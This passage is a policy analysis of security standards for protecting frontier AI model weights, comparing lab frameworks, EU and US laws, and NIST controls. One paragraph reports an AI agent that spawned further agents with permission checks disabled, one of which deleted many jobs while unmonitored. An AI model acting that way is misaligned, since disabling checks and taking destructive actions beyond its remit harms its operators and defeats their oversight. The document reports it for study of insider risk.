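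Even this vetting fails sometimes. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for nine years, passed two lie-detector tests during that time.

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows why checks at hiring are not enough. Ding joined in 2019. According to his indictment, in May 2022 he began copying confidential material into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During this period he discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founded another. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so he would appear to be at work. Google did not discover his uploads until December 2023. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic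 espionage and theft of trade secrets.

A background check in 2019 could not have found Ding's plan, which began three years later. A ban on personal accounts might have stopped the uploads, and so might software that looks for unusual copying. Controls on weights alone would not have helped, because he took designs and code.

Labs have since become more careful. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years in charge of corporate security, and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. Meta keeps its leading AI group in a building closed to other staff, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic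 also told investors that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", and that states or competitors might put pressure on staff after they join.

This shows that the labs take spies seriously, but outsiders can't tell from it how many spies the labs would catch. Turnstiles and vetting also do little about people who work for other companies. Roughly 50,000 people at outside vendors had access to Anthropic's models to rate and test them, and the vendors did the vetting, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which takes its figures from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. Anthropic wrote in the report that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. In April Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained a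 digital key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks those models included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The contractors did not reach any weights.

A drafter also has to decide whether an AI agent counts as an insider, since labs now give agents access that only employees used to have. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog commentary, describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs. None of these agents were monitored, so staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. RAND's method of sorting attackers by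 budget and staff doesn't fit such a case well.

### Leaving the strongest attackers out of scope

Anthropic's August report also lists the attackers the company's security is meant to stop, which according to ai.rud.is are cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders, as well as states that use novel chains of zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws exploited one after another. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those attackers. The company is aiming for roughly RAND's SL3, except that it does not aim to stop the most capable insiders.

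The exclusion used to be narrower. According to Anthropic's public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded until May 2025 were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. That month the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to anyone compromised by a state, and brought the protections into force. But *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that the 2026 version of the policy recommends more for the industry as a whole, including protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4.

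There are good reasons to exclude attackers whom nobody can stop. Every lab would fail a standard that required it to defeat the strongest states today, so customers and regulators could not use the standard to tell a careful lab from a careless one. Labs might also exaggerate their security to pass. Anthropic's statement is at least honest, and it shows a government clearly what the company can't do alone.

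Anthropic has also argued that some attackers would gain little from a theft. An earlier version of its policy excluded state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups with similar resources. The company expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. The argument makes sense for biological weapons, since a state that wants them can hire trained biologists.

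The argument is less convincing for other abilities. Anthropic's tests before the release of its Mythos 5 model showed a meaningful leap in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to ai.rud.is. Even a state with thousands of hackers could benefit from a model that lets them work faster. A stolen model that speeds up AI research could also help a state build the next one. Drafters who accept the argument for one kind of harm therefore have to test it again for each of the others.

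Supporters of excluding state attackers can reply that it matters how many thieves succeed. A lab that stops criminals but not states may lose a model to two or three governments, which have their own reasons to keep it away from terrorists. That would be much better than a copy on the open internet. But governments can also be robbed. In 2017 someone published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and within weeks the WannaCry attack used one of them to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

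The excluded attackers are also likely to become more interested in theft. Anthropic expects this, ai.rud.is reports, because labs are making it harder to misuse a model through customer accounts or to copy it by distillation, and stealing the weights avoids both obstacles. The distinction between states and other attackers is also changing. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI tools now let individuals carry out attacks that once needed a state's resources.

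Exclusions can also give labs an excuse. After a theft, a lab would have every reason to conclude that the attacker was a state or that the insider was sophisticated, because then it would not have broken its own rules. Proving who carried out an attack is often hard, and "sophisticated" has no agreed meaning. A standard could reduce the problem by defining excluded attackers by what they can do, such as using two or more zero-days in one operation. The lab would then have to show that the thief had done so. If the thief had used a leaked password, the theft would count as a failure even if a state was responsible.

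A standard could also require labs to detect theft by attackers they aren't required to stop. Even if a lab can't stop a state from copying a model, it may be able to notice the copying and warn the government.

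## Comparing the levels that lab policies and laws require

Labs and lawmakers have made different choices about what to protect and from whom. Most lab policies require the lab to protect a model better if it reaches a certain dangerous ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have since published such a policy. The laws mostly require a lab to have a policy and follow it, and none sets a single level of security that every frontier lab must reach.

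### What the labs promise

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April, is the most explicit about levels. It recommends one for each dangerous ability:

- "Security Level 2+" for a model that gives serious help with biological and similar weapons, with cyberattacks or with large-scale manipulation. This is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state.
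- SL3 for a model that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past.
- SL4 for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost.

Google DeepMind gives more protection to a model that automates research than to one that helps with bioweapons. It argues that a thief with enough computing power could use the research model to build much more capable ones within a short time, while the people who would gain most from the bioweapons model have few resources and probably couldn't steal it. But they wouldn't have to steal it themselves, because a crime syndicate could steal the weights and publish them for anyone to use.

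Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that could help with cyberattacks. It still thinks that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because automated defences could limit the damage after a theft. This judgement depends on how quickly defenders adapt, which other labs may reasonably estimate differently.

The label "2+" is also hard to interpret. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, nearly the same attackers Google DeepMind has in mind for 2+. The company follows RAND's goals but not its lists of controls, so RAND's study doesn't explain how 2+ differs from SL3. Google DeepMind's own notes partly explain it. The extra measures at 2+ may include background checks and a team that watches for insiders, while SL3 may add measures that stop one person from getting access alone.

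OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* uses two thresholds, High and Critical, instead of RAND's scale. They apply to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology, for example, if it could help someone with basic training create a known biological threat. For High models, OpenAI requires security practices that include several layers of defence, access limited to what each job needs, and regular outside audits. These should protect against "external and internal adversaries", but OpenAI doesn't specify how strong those adversaries are.

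OpenAI promises to halt development of Critical models until it has specified good enough safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, pointed out that the company had left those measures to be specified later.

OpenAI has a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which covers its duties under California's law and the European code. It lists encryption of unreleased weights, approval by more than one person, detailed logs, and screening of employees and contractors. It describes the list as incomplete and introduces several measures as examples.

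Anthropic's main security commitment is the ASL-3 Security Standard, part of the third of its AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company activated this level with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic started preparing before any of its models required the protections, because it expected one to reach the threshold soon. The blogger thezvi reports that under the 2026 policy the ASL-3 measures still apply to all of Anthropic's models. The measures are still meant to reach roughly SL3, and SL4 remains only a recommendation to the industry.

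Meta's and xAI's 2025 policies were less detailed. Meta's Frontier AI Framework allowed only a small group of experts to access high-risk models and promised protection against hacking and theft, but didn't specify a security level. For the most dangerous category, it promised this protection only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI's risk management framework did specify an attacker, promising security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models.

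### How the European code lost its reference to SL3

The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and machines that house them. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

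The third draft of the code, from March 2025, would have given Europe something close to a fixed minimum. It required signatories to meet at least RAND's SL3 security goal or an equivalent. It covered unreleased weights, training code and algorithmic insights.

The final text doesn't mention RAND or any numbered level. Instead, each company writes its own "Security Goal", which must name the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. The drafters kept SL3's kinds of attacker but dropped its scale for how well-funded they might be. A company could plan for an insider with a USB stick or for a ten-person syndicate with a million dollars, and in either case it would name attackers of the required kinds.

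Although the code dropped SL3, its appendix lists many specific measures that an auditor can check. A signatory should keep a register of every place where it stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and run background checks on employees and contractors who could access them. It may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. Most of the detailed measures concern weights, and the code protects a lab's ideas less than the third draft would have.

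A signatory's safety policy must also be "state-of-the-art". METR (2025), which wrote a model policy based on the code and on California's law, quotes the definition as work at the forefront of the field "that goes beyond best practice". This definition could raise the requirement as security improves, but it could also lead to a long dispute, since somebody has to decide what best practice is before judging whether a lab exceeds it.

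### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties".

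SB 53 sets no minimum standard for those practices. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A lab that commits to stopping crime syndicates therefore takes on more legal risk than one that commits to "appropriate" security, even if the first lab is much safer.

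OpenAI's two documents show how a company can manage this risk. It has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, and describes the *Preparedness Framework* as its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law. On that reading, breaking the promise to halt work on Critical models would not by itself violate the framework that California enforces. Anthropic has also published a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Keeping the two apart makes sense because a company may be more willing to try ambitious rules if each failure doesn't lead to a lawsuit. But readers have to check which document contains a promise before deciding how much to rely on it.

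New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's SB 53, and the amended act uses much of that law's wording, including the passage on unreleased weights. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill the legislature originally passed.

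A fine of $1 million is negligible for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing. But since August 2026, the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these models, has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaking the act, since the code has no penalties of its own.

| Text | Asset covered | Attackers named | What triggers stronger security | Who judges | Penalty |
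|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Weights | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and less sophisticated insiders | Originally a dangerous ability; ASL-3 now applies across its models | Anthropic, with some outside review | None |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Weights | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups at 2+; RAND's categories at SL3 and SL4 | A listed dangerous ability | Google | None |
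| OpenAI's two frameworks | Weights, training data, customer data | "External and internal adversaries" | High or Critical ability | OpenAI's leadership; the board can overrule it | None, except through SB 53 and EU law |
| Meta's 2025 framework | The model | Hackers and thieves, strength not stated | High or critical risk | Meta | None |
| xAI's 2025 framework | Critical model information | Motivated non-state actors | None stated for security | xAI | None |
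| EU code | Mainly unreleased weights | Non-state outsiders, insiders, others the company expects | Model counts as posing "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Unreleased weights | "Internal or external parties" | Computing used and company revenue | Attorney general and courts | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Unreleased weights | The same as SB 53 | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Attorney general and courts | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

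The triggers differ more than the table can show, because some are harder to assess than others. California can establish a company's revenue from its accounts. A lab needs tests, experts and judgment to decide whether its model gives "serious" help with a weapon. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If a lab gets that judgment wrong, it may never apply the security level it promised.

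### How the labs have revised their promises

Labs have changed these policies often. Anthropic alone has published at least eight versions since 2023. Some changes corrected rules that had proved awkward. After the first year, the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't rush them. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of whether staff complied.

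In May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 Security Standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this "a minor revision", but it changed which thefts would count as failures.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, saying it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent. It also argued that a single company couldn't meet some of the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has separate sections for industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of the company's own goals, and regular risk reports. Outsiders learn more about the risks than before. But a recommendation to the industry doesn't oblige Anthropic to act by a certain date, so a regulator couldn't treat the mention of SL4 as a promise.

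Anthropic strengthened outside supervision in April. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees set up to hold the company to its public mission, can now request external reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

Google DeepMind moved towards more security when it introduced level 2+ in April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomed the higher level but called the new governance section thin. That section is one paragraph, and the framework elsewhere leaves decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it.

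OpenAI's promise about Critical models had its first real test on 7 August 2026, when the company determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have Critical cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also required stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code and cut higher-risk work off from the internet. Some training and testing of Astra continued where it met the new requirements, but much other work stayed paused.

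It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires a halt until the company has specified controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that it had found only that Astra *might* be Critical, or that its new requirements were the missing standard. A critic could answer that a company shouldn't write a standard in the same weeks that it needs to meet it. Either way, the episode is evidence that these policies can affect what a lab does, since OpenAI accepted large costs and delays and promised to revise the framework.

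All three leading labs have also considered what to do if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other company. Google DeepMind may accept a lower level of security than it recommends if it at least matches what others apply to similar models. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

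The argument for such clauses is that one lab's strict security does little good if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another lab. Stelling and colleagues object that if several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, their standards could all weaken together. OpenAI's condition that it must remain stricter than the other lab slows this down but doesn't prevent it, because if a careless lab lowers its standard every year, the others can lower theirs too and still be stricter.

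### How an outside study scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them, and governs the whole process. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on every criterion.

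Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal without developing new practices.

According to the study, a company should set thresholds for measures such as protecting its model from theft. It should first state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable strength of protection, and explain why that protection keeps the risk below the limit.

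Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. If a lab hasn't said what chance of theft it would tolerate, nobody can show that SL3 is too weak or unnecessarily strict for a particular model.

The criteria behind the low scores adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to gather data on accidents. Nobody has good figures for how often a lab at a given security level would lose its weights, so a precise number for that risk might be mostly invented. Siméon Campos, who helped do the scoring, was also the lead author of the earlier paper that the benchmark comes from. Stelling and colleagues judged what companies had written down rather than what they did, so a lab with excellent security and a vague policy would score badly.

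The scores are also a year old, so they predate Anthropic's rewrite, Google DeepMind's level 2+ and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The vague wording remains, however. OpenAI's newer document promises "appropriate security mitigations", and Google DeepMind can still decide that some other level of security is "adequate".

### One theft under every text

Suppose a technician from an outside firm has a valid login to a lab's checkpoint storage. Acting alone and without anyone else's approval, she copies a late checkpoint of an unreleased model to a personal drive. Nobody has yet been hurt, and the lab discovers the theft two weeks later.

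If the lab is xAI, it has broken its 2025 promise, because the technician was a motivated non-state actor and she took critical information. Tests of the model's abilities and the quality of xAI's precautions don't affect this conclusion. xAI's policy is the shortest, but the violation is clearest under it because it promises a result.

Anthropic would probably have failed to meet its own aim, since using a valid login to copy a file isn't sophisticated. In 2024 it described plans to allow only temporary access to weights, and only with another employee's approval. Those controls should have stopped the employee, but Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding. If a foreign intelligence service had recruited her, Anthropic could argue that the standard didn't cover the theft.

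Google DeepMind's framework leaves open whether the lab would be at fault if an insider stole a model. It requires a full assessment of a new model's dangerous abilities before the first external release, so a checkpoint stolen earlier might not have been assessed. If the lab already knows that the model could help with a biological weapon, the lab should be at level 2+, but Google DeepMind mentions measures against one person acting alone only at SL3. A technician could therefore pass her background check and take the file even if the lab had every measure on its 2+ list in place. If the model had reached the SL3 threshold, the theft would be much harder to excuse.

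Under OpenAI's policies, the lab has broken its rule that access should follow job needs if the technician's job didn't require access and the model had reached High. If the lab never screened her, it has also broken the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies screening to contractors as well as employees. The missing second approval is not clearly a breach, because OpenAI gives multi-party approval only as an example of its access controls. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the answer also depends on Meta's decisions about how risky the model is and whether the technician belonged to the small group allowed to use it.

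The European code requires appropriate measures, not perfect ones, so the theft alone doesn't prove that the lab breached the code. The AI Office would ask whether the lab's Security Goal covered insiders, whether the stolen copy was in the register, and whether anyone had checked the technician's background. If any answer was no, the lab would have failed to comply, unless it had an equivalent measure. The lab would also have to report the theft within five days of learning of it, because the code treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious incident.

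Under California's SB 53, a lab would have to report stolen weights only if the theft resulted in death or bodily injury, because otherwise the theft does not count as a critical safety incident. The attorney general could still sue if the lab had broken its published framework, so the outcome depends on which lab it is and how carefully its lawyers worded that framework. New York's act will treat thefts after 1 January in much the same way.

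## Turning a security level into specific controls

A lab that has promised to reach SL3 still has to decide which machines to isolate, which actions to log and whose approval to require. Drafters usually build on existing standards. RAND's lists of controls refer to documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. According to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent, and SL4 includes standards for "high-impact" systems. NIST wrote SP 800-171 for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Following it alone would give a lab's model weights about the same protection as that information, so RAND adds many measures of its own.

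### The frameworks that already exist

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of hundreds of controls in 20 families, from access control to staff vetting. A companion document, SP 800-53B, sorts them into low, moderate and high baselines according to how much harm a failure would cause. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, but it is voluntary for everyone else. Many of the controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. One, for example, requires it to disable a departing employee's access within a period it chooses. A lab could write "one hour" or "two weeks" and comply either way, so the catalogue doesn't fix a level of security until somebody fills in the blanks. The current version, Release 5.2.0 from August 2025, mainly improved the controls on software updates and left the baselines unchanged (NIST, 2025).

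ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation identifies security risks, chooses controls and checks that they work. ISO/IEC 27002 describes the controls themselves. Both had their last major revision in 2022. A company can hire an independent auditor to certify it under 27001, but the company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. A frontier lab could hold a valid certificate that covers its customer service but not its research cluster.

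In a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses whether a company's controls meet security criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company can also choose to be assessed on other criteria, such as availability and confidentiality. Each company designs its own controls, so two labs with clean reports may protect their model weights quite differently.

The work specific to AI is less finished. Since 2025, NIST has been developing overlays that adapt SP 800-53 to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. A frontier lab would need the overlay for developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes this overlay as linking SP 800-53 controls to the parts of a model that earlier NIST guidance identified as critical. But NIST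 began with predictive AI, the kind that screens job applications, and the newest document it lists is an outline from January 2026. It had hoped to publish a first draft for comment in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. The overlays will be voluntary. The project got its present name in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

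NIST is also writing a broader guide, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first is about protecting a model. The guide is a preliminary draft from December 2025. NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, lists three working sessions on it in April and May 2026 on its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*.

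The European standard from ETSI is ready to use, but it is a baseline for AI systems in general, including a shop's chatbot. It doesn't set a security level for a lab that expects spies to target it.

### Measures with no standard behind them

Mitch and colleagues compared each of the 126 measures in RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five documents: SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27002, the payment card rules, a list of performance goals from CISA, and the NSA's guidance on deploying AI systems. They found no explicit standard for several of the measures. The study lists the most critical of these gaps but doesn't give a total, so it doesn't show what share of RAND's list the existing frameworks cover.

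The left column below lists some of the gaps, and the right column lists decisions a drafter would have to make to turn each measure into a checkable rule.

| Measure without a detailed standard | What a drafter would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of interactions with the weights | Which programs may read the weights, and what counts as unusual reading |
| Limits on output | How much data may leave, and from which machines |
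| Automated and manual attempts to steal the weights | What access and time the testers get, and what counts as success |
| Honeypots (decoys that nobody has an honest reason to touch) | How realistic they must be, and who may know about them |
| Continuing checks for compromise on every device with access | How often to check, and how deeply |
| Vetting of investors and others with influence | How large a stake triggers vetting, and what disqualifies someone |
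| Four independent security layers | When two layers count as independent |
| Putting leak prevention ahead of other company goals | What evidence would show that a company does this |

Access to weights is hard to monitor because machines use the weights all day. On a server that answers customers, the weights sit in the accelerators' memory, and the server uses them for every answer. A log of who opened the file may record one event when the server starts and nothing when an intruder later copies the weights out of memory. SP 800-53 has a family of controls on logging, but a useful rule for weights would have to describe normal use closely enough for copying to stand out.

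A limit on output is easier to reason about. Suppose a checkpoint takes up two terabytes and the machines that hold it can send out only one gigabyte an hour. A thief would need about 83 days to copy the whole file over that connection, which gives the lab time to notice. Mitch and colleagues describe software that slows the output when it detects attempted extraction, with limits built into hardware at higher security levels. A limit is harder to choose for machines that serve the public. A very large service could legitimately send out a trillion word fragments in a day, or roughly four terabytes of text, which is twice the size of the checkpoint. A drafter would probably have to set the limit for each server or small group of servers rather than for the whole service.

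RAND also wants labs to try to steal their own weights. Software inside the protected environment should continually try to extract the weights and send them out, and a team of people should periodically try to break in and do the same. Many standards already call for penetration tests, in which hired attackers usually produce a list of flaws. An exfiltration test can also measure how much of a model left the lab before anyone noticed. That measurement is of little use unless the testers are skilled, and nobody has agreed on how skilled they must be.

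*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of more than 20 experts and leaders ranked specifications for top-tier attack testing as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests. The experts did the ranking, but Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, so the result deserves some caution.

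Some gaps exist because the technology is too new to standardise. Confidential computing, which the same experts ranked fourth in importance, keeps data isolated even from the machine's operator. Recent accelerators support it, but as of 2025 nobody had used it at the scale of frontier training, according to Mitch and colleagues. They recommend pilot projects first. A standard that required it immediately would oblige labs to buy something hardware vendors might not yet be able to supply.

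### Why defences at the edge miss a training cluster

*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, examined the same problem by comparing widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. Its main finding is that the standards were written for a different kind of data centre. Much of their advice still applies, but it is poorly suited to the network inside a training cluster.

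A conventional data centre concentrates its defences where its network meets the outside world. A firewall or similar device there inspects incoming requests and outgoing replies, which engineers call north-south traffic, and blocks whatever breaks the rules. In a training cluster, most of the traffic is east-west, meaning it moves between machines inside the network.

During training, thousands of accelerators each process a different portion of the data and calculate their own corrections to the weights. They have to combine those corrections before the next step, so they repeatedly exchange huge amounts of data in sudden bursts, none of which passes through the firewall at the network's edge.

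Moving the firewall inside the cluster doesn't solve the problem. An inspection device in the path could slow the whole run, because when one accelerator has to wait for a message, the others may have to wait too. The devices companies use elsewhere may not cope with the volume. Clusters also rely on remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through the second machine's operating system, so the data bypasses security software that monitors the operating system. Even a device that could read everything would have trouble distinguishing theft from training, because a healthy cluster constantly moves large blocks of numbers between machines. SecurityWeek, reporting on an analysis by Lava Labs, says these networks are often unencrypted and poorly monitored.

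An intruder who controls one machine could use such a network to reach weights on other machines or to corrupt the training run. To steal the weights, the intruder must also send them out, and a limit on outgoing data can catch the transfer regardless of what happened inside the network. Sabotage doesn't require sending the weights out, so the blind spot is probably worse for sabotage than for theft.

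That reassurance is weaker when a cluster spans several sites and has no single perimeter. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July, points out that companies now link distant data centres to train one model together. Microsoft, for example, connects its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables. Traffic that used to stay in one building now crosses long distances, where an attacker may be able to intercept it.

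Another weak point in each server is the baseboard management controller, a small second computer that staff can reach over a separate network even if the main operating system has crashed. They use it to restart the server, change how it starts up and update its firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system. Large AI data centres can't easily do without these controllers. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware there fails every day and sometimes every hour, and sending a technician to each machine would take too long.

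An attacker who takes over a controller gains the same powers, and a leaked password or a flaw in the remote interface may be enough to do it. The attacker can then install altered firmware, which most security software can't detect and which remains even if the lab wipes the disk and reinstalls the operating system. The attacker can also try to take over other controllers, either from that server or directly over the management network. The most valuable target is the central system that sends commands to all the controllers, because whoever controls it can alter thousands of servers with the tool staff use for routine updates. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as one of the most sensitive in the data centre, isolating it and vetting firmware suppliers.

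SP 800-53 can be read as covering these problems, but it doesn't clearly require a lab to address them. One control requires an organisation to monitor communications at its outer boundary and at "key internal managed interfaces", which could include the links between accelerators and the management network. The organisation decides which interfaces are key, so a lab could decide that its cluster has none, and its auditor might accept that.

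The foundation's analysis also assumes the simplest case, a data centre with one owner and one user. Labs that rent from cloud companies may share buildings, networks and even chips with other customers. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if a machine doesn't clear an accelerator's memory properly after a job, the next customer may be able to read what remains. They conclude that there are still no established security standards specific to AI data centres. Their draft covers only the computing environment, and a separate project will deal with the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff.

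### Checkpoint storage, written both ways

Whoever fills these gaps has to word each new rule as a prescription or as an outcome, and a rule for checkpoint storage can fail either way. A prescriptive version might read:

> The lab shall encrypt every checkpoint, store it only on servers listed in a register, and obtain the approval of two employees before anyone copies it elsewhere.

Suppose a lab does all this, but its training program splits each checkpoint into several hundred pieces and writes them first to drives inside the training machines, because that is faster. The program moves them to the registered servers a few minutes later. The lab's policy defines a checkpoint as the complete set on the registered servers, so nobody encrypts or registers the pieces while they are on the training machines. An intruder collects them from there.

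The intruder could also take over the program that moves the checkpoints. Two employees can't approve a transfer every hour of the night, so they have already given the program permanent approval. The program also holds the encryption key, which it needs to make the transfers. An auditor who checked the register, the encryption and the approval form would find nothing wrong.

An outcome-based rule might read:

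> No person or program acting alone shall be able to remove a usable copy of a checkpoint from the lab's control without the lab detecting it within one hour.

A requirement that no attacker be able to steal the model covers theft in scattered pieces and theft through a program with permanent approval. However, the lab then has to judge whether it has protected against everything an attacker might do. Its security team might try to copy a checkpoint from an engineer's laptop, set off an alarm and conclude that the lab complies, without testing the management controllers. An auditor who suspects that another route exists may have to find it to show that the lab doesn't comply. A year without alarms doesn't establish compliance either, since it could mean that nobody stole anything or that the monitoring doesn't work.

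The word "usable" is also open to dispute. Engineers can often store a model's weights with less numerical precision, which makes the file much smaller and the model only slightly worse. A lab that watches for transfers the size of the original could miss the smaller copy, and its lawyers could argue afterwards that the stolen version wasn't usable.

Mitch and colleagues worry that strict rules imposed from outside encourage a "checklist mentality", in which a company does the minimum. Their sketches of possible AI security regimes mostly combine the two styles. Even the strictest, which a government would enforce, would leave labs some freedom in how they meet the hardest requirements, especially those meant to stop state attackers, because good practice is still changing. That is sensible, but it gives labs the most freedom on the requirements that outsiders will find hardest to check.

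A drafter could keep the outcome-based rule for checkpoints, make encryption, the register and the approvals a minimum, and add a test:

> Every three months, testers with a research engineer's normal access shall have two weeks to try to remove a full-size dummy checkpoint. The lab shall stop them before they have removed 5% of it.

The dummy contains random numbers, so nothing is lost if the testers succeed. The figures are arbitrary and people would argue about them, but the argument would be about something measurable. The test also shows which attacker the rule is for. Someone with an engineer's login resembles an SL3 insider, so passing would not be evidence that the lab could stop a state with several zero-days.

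### An overlay or a new standard

These requirements could go into an overlay on SP 800-53 or into a separate standard. To create an overlay, NIST's method is to select controls from the catalogue, reword them where necessary, add guidance and fill in the blanks. An overlay for frontier labs could require them to cut off a departing employee's access within one hour. It could close the loophole described above by specifying that the accelerator network and the management network are always "key" interfaces. It could also add the checkpoint test as a new control.

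An overlay saves the most work on stolen passwords, outdated software and careless staff, where labs need the same protection as other companies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) chose an overlay for their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* because high-security organisations already use SP 800-53 and could easily adopt the additions, and because the format shows exactly what is new. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the high-impact baseline. Labs that have followed ISO/IEC 27001 instead could keep some of their work, since NIST publishes tables that match its controls to the ISO ones.

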